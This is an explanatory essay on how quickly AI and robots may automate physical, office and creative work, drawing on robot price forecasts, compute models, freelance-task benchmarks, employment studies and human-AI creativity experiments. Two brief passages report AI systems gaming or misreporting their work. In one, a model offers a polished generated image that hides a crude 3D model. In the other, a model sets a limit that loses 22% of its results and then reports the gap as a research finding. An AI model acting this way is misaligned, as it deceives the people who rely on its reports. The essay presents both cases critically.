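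Kording and Marinescu expect robots to get cheaper much more slowly than AI. They report that the average price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation. That price halved every 13 years, whereas the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. The 2025 figure appears to come from a 2021 projection, and humanoid prices are currently falling faster. According to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a Chinese report on IDC's data, humanoid shipments rose by 432% in a year and revenue by 323%. The average price therefore fell by about a fifth, although a shift towards small, cheap models may account for part of the fall.

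Even cheap, capable robots would take time to build in large numbers. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and the firm has since raised the figure to more than 750,000. Elon Musk has suggested much faster growth, telling investors in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year from one company. *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls estimates of demand "inherently speculative" because nobody knows when firms will adopt robots on a large scale.

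Trade policy could slow production further. In July the United States stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though existing models can stay on sale. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) forecasts that American humanoid makers won't reach mass production until the end of 2028. These companies still depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earths. If the restriction lasts, IDC expects American humanoid shipments in 2030 to be 58% below its main forecast.

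IDC's global forecast implies that makers will have built about 1.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If all of them went to the United States and each did one person's job, they would replace about 2% of the country's manual workers. The number of robots after that depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The table shows when the world would have a billion robots, roughly one for every three or four workers, if no robot ever wore out.

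| Assumption | A billion robots in |
|---|---|
| Humanoid production doubles every year after 2030 | 2040 |
| It doubles until it matches today's motor vehicle output, then stops growing | 2046 |
| The stock of industrial robots keeps growing by 9% a year | 2087 |

The earliest date would require factories to make more than 700 million humanoids in 2040, about eight times the number of motor vehicles they now make in a year. The latest date depends on robots never becoming much more useful than today's factory arms. Neither seems likely, but they show why people who accept the same facts about current robots can disagree by decades about when physical jobs will be automated.

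### A calculation that puts the gap at 81 years

A model based on compute growth gives a similar spread. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from Pascual Restrepo's model, in which machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on. Bara divides that work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes physical tasks need far more compute. In his numerical example, AI can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92.

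Let α be the compute needed to replace one hour of human work, and L the number of hours people work in a year. Machines can take over a kind of work completely once the available compute reaches αL. If compute starts at Q₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, this happens after

t = ln(αL / Q₀) / g

years. Subtracting the cognitive date from the physical date removes both L and Q₀, which leaves

gap = ln(α_physical / α_cognitive) / g

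Bara sets α at 10¹⁴ computing operations for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work, which is 10 million times higher. He assumes compute grows about 22% a year (g = 0.2). At that rate, a 10-million-fold increase takes 81 years (ln(10 million)/g ≈ 16.1/0.2), which is the gap between automating cognitive and physical work. If compute tripled every year instead (g ≈ 1.1), the gap would shrink to 15 years.

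The ratio is just as uncertain. The ranges in Bara's paper imply that physical work could need from 100 to 10 million times as much computing speed as cognitive work. His example uses the top of that range.

| Cost of physical work relative to cognitive work | Gap if compute grows 22% a year | Gap if compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 8 years |
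| 10 million times | 81 years | 15 years |

The dates are even less reliable than the gap. The world's AI chips could perform an estimated 10²² operations per second in 2025, but Bara treats this as the number they perform per year. Correcting this would move the automation of physical work from year 92 to about year 6. It would also mean that AI had enough compute to do all cognitive work 75 years ago. The example illustrates how the model works but is not useful for predicting dates.

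The claim that physical work requires a lot of compute also needs better support. Bara cites an essay by Erdil for the amount of compute robots need, but the essay doesn't contain those figures. Erdil estimates that the whole human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as one advanced AI chip. A plumber's brain uses that much computation for both thinking and movement. If Erdil is right, robots mainly lack good algorithms and data, and a breakthrough in either could suddenly reduce the compute that physical work requires.

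Bara also considers whether some essential physical tasks are impossible to automate at any price. People would then keep a fixed share of national income however much compute there was. But people already do these tasks with brains of finite computing power, so the obstacle would have to be something other than computing power, such as the robot's body or the law. Bara's equations include compute but no robots, so they can't be used to estimate how long it would take to build enough robots.

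### Do returns to intelligence level off?

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, make a different argument for the importance of physical work. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a body or a machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. Intelligence helps people use their hands and machines with less waste, much as a better recipe helps a cook. But the physical work still has to be done, and more intelligence adds nothing once there is no waste left to remove.

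Kording and Marinescu express this with a standard production function:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ sets the weight of the physical sector. The value of ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and total output has a ceiling if P stays fixed, however much I grows. Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6. If the two sectors have equal weight and start at the same size, and P stays fixed, the first doubling of I raises total output by 36%, the fourth by 12% and the seventh by 3%.

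The strength of this effect depends on σ, which nobody has measured for intelligence and physical work. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute between capital and labour. They also note that computing power grew enormously, but information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak. This supports diminishing returns to earlier kinds of machine intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could design a better robot or run the factory that makes it.

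The main reply to their argument is that AI could also increase the physical inputs. It could direct human labour, for instance by using a camera and an earpiece to guide a former office worker through an electrical repair. Many such workers might be available, because in Kording and Marinescu's model automation pushes people out of intelligence work and into physical work. AI instructions could replace much of the knowledge a trade requires, but not the manual skill that comes with practice. The number of people would also still limit how much work they could do.

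AI could also speed up robot production by improving robots' design and control, and robots could then help build more robots. This would weaken the argument more seriously, because the number of robots, unlike the number of people, could keep doubling. Better software can also make existing robots more useful without a new factory, as Figure's household test suggests. But new robots still need motors, metals and electricity, and mines and power stations take years to build, even with perfect plans.

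Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people at scale in physical work. They would then redraw the boundary between their model's two sectors, so that one contained the work people still did and the other the work machines did. If people had no work left, wages in the model would fall to zero. They consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. Humanoid prices have fallen recently, which weakens the first reason, but $29,600 is still expensive for a robot that fails at almost half of its household chores.

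## How much intellectual work has been automated so far?

By July 2026, the best AI model tested could complete about one in six freelance projects to a professional standard, up from one in forty in October 2025. On clearly described office tasks, leading models matched or beat professionals most of the time. Employment has changed far less. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and the clearest change in jobs that AI may have caused is weaker hiring of young people in some occupations.

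### A test made from freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI can finish a whole paid project without help. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and buying samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few had cost more than $10,000.

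An AI agent gets each project's written brief and the files needed for the work. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's finished version and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between judges. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

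The standard is strict in one way, because a slightly worse logo counts as a failure even if a client might accept it at a hundredth of the price. In other ways the test is easier than freelancing. The researchers left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and the person who had already done the job supplied the brief, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client wants first. The researchers also left out back-end programming, which is hard to judge in a web browser. AI is good at programming, so including it would probably have raised the scores.

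### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) and from Scale's ranking. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
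| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1% because the judging was unfinished. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges could score only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and 35 passes out of 218 is 16.1%. The Center's figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so the judges probably scored the other 22 projects later and passed three of them. The difference between the two figures is much smaller than the sampling error. With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 21%.

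Some of the rise came from the researchers giving the agents a better setup. In the original tests, an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first one revised it. The Center found that this criticism improved the results, but it did not publish scores for older models with the new setup. An employer would use the better setup too, so the July scores are still a fair guide to what AI could do by then.

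They are a worse guide to what AI could do profitably. If every attempt had used its full $150 limit, each project Fable 5 completed successfully would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average professional fee of $633. The actual cost was lower because the researchers set the limit high enough for most attempts to finish within it, and AI prices fall quickly. But a client would also have had to work out which one of every six results was good.

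AI could not reliably judge the work either. The Center adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for older models matched that of human judges, then had it judge GPT-5.5's work. The AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while people passed 6.3%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in design software, which agents are still poor at using.

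Longer freelance projects were no harder for AI agents than short ones, which is evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because errors accumulate over many steps. Agents finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. We therefore can't use METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete to predict when AI will be able to do most freelance projects.

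### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on another test

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. In September 2025, the best models did so on just under half. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the freelance projects. Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so most of the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores must come from the tasks or from how people judge them.

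GDPval tasks mostly require documents, such as legal briefs, care plans and presentations. The instructions are clear, all the necessary material is attached, and the model gets one attempt. Mazeika and colleagues describe these tasks as common to many professions, including writing, web research and administration. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often require a finished object, such as an animation or a 3D model, whose parts have to fit together. Among the early failures, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. In some, a house changed shape from one view to the next.

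Good formatting may also have impressed graders and raised the GDPval scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professional on 48% of tasks that called for a slide presentation but on only 14% of those that called for plain text. The plain-text tasks may have been harder, though, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

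Comparisons with people have become rarer as the models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a rating for the company's July models from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that runs GDPval tasks and compares models' answers with one another. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Because the scale includes no professionals' work, it can show that models are still overtaking each other but not how far ahead of people they are.

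### What newer models can do

The newest model in Scale's July ranking is Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since, and their results on other tests suggest that they would do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows that run across several business programs. Fable 5 scored 17.4%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks and favours work with a definite right answer, because programs check the answers. Even on these tasks, the leading model in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed only 45.9%.

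Gemini's score on the same exam rises to 77.4% when partly finished work earns credit. Partial credit can make AI look much closer to replacing someone than it is. When the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the two best met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

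Epoch is one small organisation, and its average excludes a task that AI usually does correctly. The researchers dropped basic charting from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once AI has mastered them will keep showing that AI falls short, even as the staff have less work to do.

Nobody has tested AI on most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI tests to the US government's catalogue of occupations and found that they covered 924 of its 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor sells expert help to AI developers and has an interest in showing that more tests are needed, but the gaps are clear. The tests reached 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice. A score on any of these tests is a poor estimate of the share of all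 intellectual work that AI could do. People use AI for less work than it could do, about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026 under the assumptions behind Anthropic's scenarios.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Firms that need fewer people often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so any effect of AI on employment should appear first among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, looked for this effect in the records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect and tracked employment by age. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to their peers in less exposed ones. Employment of older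 workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales, but it can't rule out causes that mainly affected junior staff in exposed occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, which would have hurt young programmers anyway. The pattern was similar when technology firms were left out, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Payroll records also don't show what happened to the young people missing from these jobs. Some may have found other work or stayed at university.

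Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but by 2024 their earnings and hours had barely changed compared with other workers', and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. The survey covered people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss graduates who hadn't been hired. The American and Danish findings could both be right if AI had so far reduced hiring without affecting existing staff.

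Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found some evidence for this in the online résumés of workers at about 285,000 American firms. Firms that advertised for people to integrate AI into their business later employed fewer junior workers than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer. But firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and could already have been planning to hire fewer juniors. All three studies cover a period before agents could complete a week's software work, so we can learn little from them about the effects of the agents available now.

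Early in 2026, Peter McCrory of Anthropic and Maxim Massenkoff combined the US government's household survey with data on what people use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI since late 2022, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. The unemployment rate excludes people who aren't looking for work, such as graduates who have given up the search. McCrory's July forecast of no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI covers only one year, so it doesn't contradict Dario Amodei's warning about the next five.

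### Layoffs and the November jobs figures

Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month, so AI was the stated reason for about 0.3% of the total.

The count depends on what companies choose to announce. A struggling firm may blame AI because investors prefer efficiency to falling sales, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, and the payroll evidence suggests that these matter most. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend predicted. These extra jobs outnumber the announced layoffs, but a dismissed graphic designer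 is unlikely to take a job laying cable, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

The national jobs figures for November were weak, but they don't clearly point to AI as the cause. HRD America reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that hiring stalled while unemployment was 4.0%. A loss of 6,000 jobs is indistinguishable from no change, because the government's monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000. Stalled hiring fits the evidence on young workers, but high interest rates or uncertainty about trade could also cause it. The totals rule out mass unemployment so far, but they don't show how many people firms would have hired without AI.

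### Why jobs outlast the tasks that AI can do

A firm that wants to automate part of a job has to separate that part from the rest. Suppose a project manager spends half of a 40-hour week writing schedules and progress reports. AI can write them in seconds, but only the manager knows that one supplier is always late and that the client disliked the last plan. If it takes 12 hours a week to give the AI this information and correct its drafts, the firm saves eight hours instead of 20, and it still needs a manager. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how finely firms divide work between people, and the same cost limits how finely firms can divide work between people and machines.

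Freelance projects are easier for AI than a typical employee's work, because someone has already separated the project from the rest of the client's business and written a brief. A score of 15.8% on freelance projects could therefore overstate how much of an employee's work AI could take over, although office jobs also include more of the kinds of documents that AI writes well.

Some jobs also involve tasks that nobody can list in advance. A head teacher may spend the morning on a broken boiler, an angry parent and a timetable with two classes in one room. AI might help with each problem once someone has described it, but much of the head's work is noticing problems, deciding which can wait and persuading people to accept the answer. Epoch's test supports this on a small scale, since the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work that called for judgement.

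Customers may also buy more when the work gets cheaper. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work in a service, each unit needs only 1 − *s* as much human time. Suppose that human time is the only cost and the price falls in proportion. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, the total amount of human work becomes

L / L₀ = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

where L₀ is the amount of human work before automation.

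| Share of the work that AI does | Human work if ε = 0.5 | Human work if ε = 1 | Human work if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −29% | no change | +41% |
| 90% | −68% | no change | +216% |
| 100% | none left | none left | none left |

When demand responds strongly to price, employment can keep growing until AI does nearly all of an occupation's work, and then disappear. An occupation that is still hiring may therefore be close to full automation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, offers some evidence of growing demand: AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of freelance work. But both companies benefit from that conclusion, and larger AI projects make up for work that clients have stopped posting only if there are enough of them.

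Firms also take time to reorganise. A manager whose team needs fewer people may wait for someone to leave instead of dismissing anyone, and may keep a process that works until a competitor becomes noticeably cheaper.

### Do these causes only delay the loss of jobs?

People who expect rapid automation can accept all of this and reply that it only delays automation. An AI system that reads the project manager's email and listens to the meetings would no longer need 12 hours of explanation. New firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. Companies will eventually have as many contracts as they want, however cheap contracts become.

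Bank tellers are a good test of this reply, because cash machines took over one of their main tasks. The economist James Bessen found that the average American urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and the number of tellers hardly fell (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling other services. Growth in demand had protected their jobs for decades, but after 2010 customers began to bank by phone and had less reason to visit a branch. Banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by about a third.

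The reply is strongest for jobs in which one person does all the tasks because information is hard to pass on. If one person has to write the reports because that person attended the meetings, then an AI that could handle the meetings should write the reports as well. Keeping a human for part of the work would mean passing information back and forth, so the difficulty that now protects the whole job would become a reason to automate all of it. Such a job might change little for years and then disappear quickly.

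The argument is weaker where the obstacle is not AI's ability. A court may require a human lawyer, and parents may insist on a head teacher they can hold responsible. Better AI doesn't remove these reasons, although laws and attitudes can change. Demand also won't necessarily run out soon in every market, since people have kept wanting more healthcare as they have grown richer.

Delay also affects who bears the loss. If one worker in thirty retires each year, an occupation can shrink by 29% in ten years without dismissing anyone, as long as it hires nobody. Older workers would keep their jobs, but young people would be unable to start. American payroll records already show signs of this pattern in the most exposed occupations. Once the older workers retired, firms would have few experienced people to check AI's work.

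## Do people still improve creative work when AI can do it alone?

In most recent experiments, judges rate stories and ideas from AI alone higher than those from ordinary people. Having a person work with the AI has barely raised the ratings, but it has made the works more varied. Whether people become the bottleneck in creative work or can be left out of it therefore depends largely on how much that variety is worth and whether AI could supply it too.

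### Helping a person and improving on AI

Suppose a copywriter's slogans score 5 out of 10 when she works alone and 6 when she uses AI, but AI alone scores 7. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy is a stricter standard that requires the two together to do better than either alone. An employer who cares only about quality would have reason to keep the copywriter only if she and AI achieved synergy, which they don't here.

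*Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to ChatGPT makes people's writing more creative. The 360 participants, mostly economics students, wrote about what they would create if they could do it with their thoughts alone, and some of them could use ChatGPT. Access raised creativity ratings, but only among participants who used it. Asking ChatGPT for ideas helped mainly when participants then put its wording into their own text. The experiment did not include texts written by ChatGPT alone, which might have scored just as well.

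*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

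The losses came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options and the combination fell short by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the comparisons involved creation and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well. Most of the experiments took place before ChatGPT was in wide use, so they are out of date, but one of their findings may still apply.

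Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which was better to begin with. When people outperformed AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when AI outperformed people, it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone. One research team ran the same experiment on photographs of birds and on hotel reviews, some of them fake, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People were right about 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was still four percentage points below the AI's own accuracy, so people must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

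If creative work follows this pattern, people's contribution will shrink and then turn negative as AI overtakes them, much as a chess player or a doctor may do harm by overruling a better machine. But in more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain, but it is far too uncertain to rely on. An AI that writes better stories than most people might still be worse than them at one stage, such as deciding what the story is about.

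People may also need practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment gave participants 30 trials, with no practice beforehand and no feedback on their answers. Combinations gained 0.12 standard deviations in studies with feedback and lost 0.17 in those without it. When the AI's suggestions came with explanations, they gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. However, both gains are compatible with zero, and no study varied feedback while holding everything else constant. The finding is also less encouraging for creative work than for decisions, because a story has no correct answer to learn from and a novelist may wait years to find out whether a book was any good.

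There is some evidence of synergy with newer models. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players looked for a hidden word and learned how close in meaning each guess was. Groups that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average best score of 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 72.8 for a mix of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The AI players nearly always stayed close to the best guess so far, even when it was a poor one, while people tried something different. Mixed groups also beat all-human groups overall, although the all-human groups had caught up by the last rounds. AI alone did worst of all, so this is another case in which people were better to begin with. Finding a word that someone else has chosen is also only loosely similar to making something new.

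### One person in a chain of AI writers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where in the writing process a person is most useful. They divided the writing of a short story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. At each step, a different person or a fresh run of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, worked on what the previous step had produced. Some stories were written entirely by people and some entirely by AI. For the rest, people took one of the four roles (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising) and AI took the others. The 333 writers in the experiment helped produce 427 versions of stories.

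Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them. To measure diversity, the researchers used software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared stories that different chains had produced from the same prompt. The diversity score is one minus the stories' average similarity, so identical stories would score zero.

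| Who did the work | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People did every step | 4.35 | 0.53 |
| AI did every step | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | close to all-AI | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | close to all-AI | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 4.54 | 0.40 |

The all-AI stories had higher ratings but were much more alike. Two AI chains with the same prompt both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. From that prompt, one human chain produced a story about an AI's first moments of consciousness, and another produced one about scientists who feared an AI would become conscious. When revising, people often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, whereas the AI mostly paraphrased.

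A single human planner recovered about half of the lost diversity and kept creativity near the all-AI level. Later AI writers reworded the story but mostly kept the planned plot. A human drafter helped less, because they were already working from an AI plan and later AI revisions made the stories more alike. Human revisers added the most diversity, since no AI reworked the text after them, but their stories' ratings fell towards the all-human level. Human reviewers added almost no diversity, because the AI revisers made little use of their advice. The reviewers also enjoyed the work less than the people who wrote drafts.

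The creativity results are less certain than the diversity results. Creativity dropped with human revisers and rose slightly with human reviewers, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the all-AI chains and any of the mixed ones. With only about two dozen chains of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The safest reading is that one person made the stories more varied but did not clearly make them better or worse.

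The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which probably makes people look more useful than they would be now, because a newer model would likely earn higher ratings and leave less for a person to improve. The researchers also used settings that made the model's output unusually predictable. Allowing more randomness, or giving each AI writer a different persona, raised diversity but not to the human level.

The choice of participants has the opposite effect. None of the writers was a professional, and a good novelist might revise an AI story without lowering its rating. The raters were not experts either, which may have favoured the AI.

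### AI against trained writers

Experiments with trained writers suggest that the result depends heavily on who judges the work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with three AI models. The writers and the models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which.

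In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert readers preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI had only instructions and examples to work from. General readers thought the AI passages were better written. Ordinary people's ratings of AI stories in the chain experiment may therefore be a poor guide to what an editor would think of them.

After the researchers fine-tuned an AI model by training it further on one author's complete works, the expert readers changed their minds and chose the AI passage 62% of the time. General readers preferred it by a wider margin. Fine-tuning had removed habits, such as frequent clichés, that experts disliked in the earlier AI passages. Some of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that preferring the AI's work had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

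This is strong evidence that training in creative writing does not protect writers from competition from AI, at least in passages of about a page. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel was $81, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged, although someone would still have to turn that text into a coherent book. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones might need less fine-tuning to satisfy experts.

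But people had contributed a lot to the AI passages before the AI wrote anything. The researchers specified the content in detail, which is much of what the human planners did in the story chains. The fine-tuned models also depended on work that an author had spent decades writing. And the human competitors were imitating someone else's style, which readers don't usually want from a novelist. The experiment shows that AI can take over writing in an existing style. It doesn't test whether AI could develop a style that readers would later want to imitate, or whether a writer working with the fine-tuned model would have beaten either one alone.

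### AI partners in place of human ones

People might still be useful as critics, since most writers and designers improve their work by showing it to someone, though the critic may not have to be human. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4 work out how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive office parties and save water. In one arrangement, one copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it until the critic gave it 10 out of 10, which took about four rounds. In the other, both copies proposed and criticised.

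Judges rated the ideas of both kinds of AI pair as more creative than those of 102 human pairs on all three problems. A single AI with only one attempt beat the human pairs on the first two problems but not on saving water. Feedback from a second AI was therefore enough to give GPT-4 an advantage over human pairs on the water problem.

The experiment had no condition in which a person worked with AI, so it can't show whether a person would have improved the AI pairs' ideas or made them worse. GPT-4 was already old when the results came out, and newer models would probably have won by more. But the people came from a university's volunteer pool and earned £7 for a 40-minute session, so they may not have tried as hard as professionals would. Working in pairs may also have held them back. Luan and colleagues point out that people who work together avoid disagreement and have to take turns.

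*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with the more recent models GPT-4.1 and o3. Judges scored each idea for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. AI teams averaged 0.30 and human teams 0.15, almost entirely because the AI ideas were more novel. The advantage also held among the best ideas, with the top 5% of AI ideas scoring 0.53 and the top 5% of human ideas 0.37.

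Discussion with other AI agents raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.21 to as much as 0.31, but made little difference to o3, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers. If a model's own reasoning can replace an AI critic, it may also partly replace a human one.

### Research ideas before and after testing

These ratings can mislead, because an idea can sound good and fail when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much this matters for research on language models. They gave 43 researchers one idea each, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. One group of experts had scored the ideas beforehand and another scored the finished projects, neither knowing where the ideas came from.

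| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had looked clearly better on paper, but their scores fell much further than those of the human ideas, which ended up slightly ahead. With so few projects, that final difference could be chance, but the experiment does show that the AI's initial lead disappeared. The results of Luan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues could shrink in the same way, since nobody tried out the cafeteria menus or the water-saving schemes.

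The experiment is mainly evidence about human judgement. Expert reviewers overrated the AI ideas by about two points out of ten, so they would have been unreliable at picking out the good ones. The results don't show that today's AI has worse research ideas than people, because models have improved a great deal since 2024. Once AI can produce ideas with almost no effort, progress is limited by the hundred hours it takes to test each one. People would be the bottleneck in testing only until AI could run the tests itself.

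### Why variety can matter when no single work is worse

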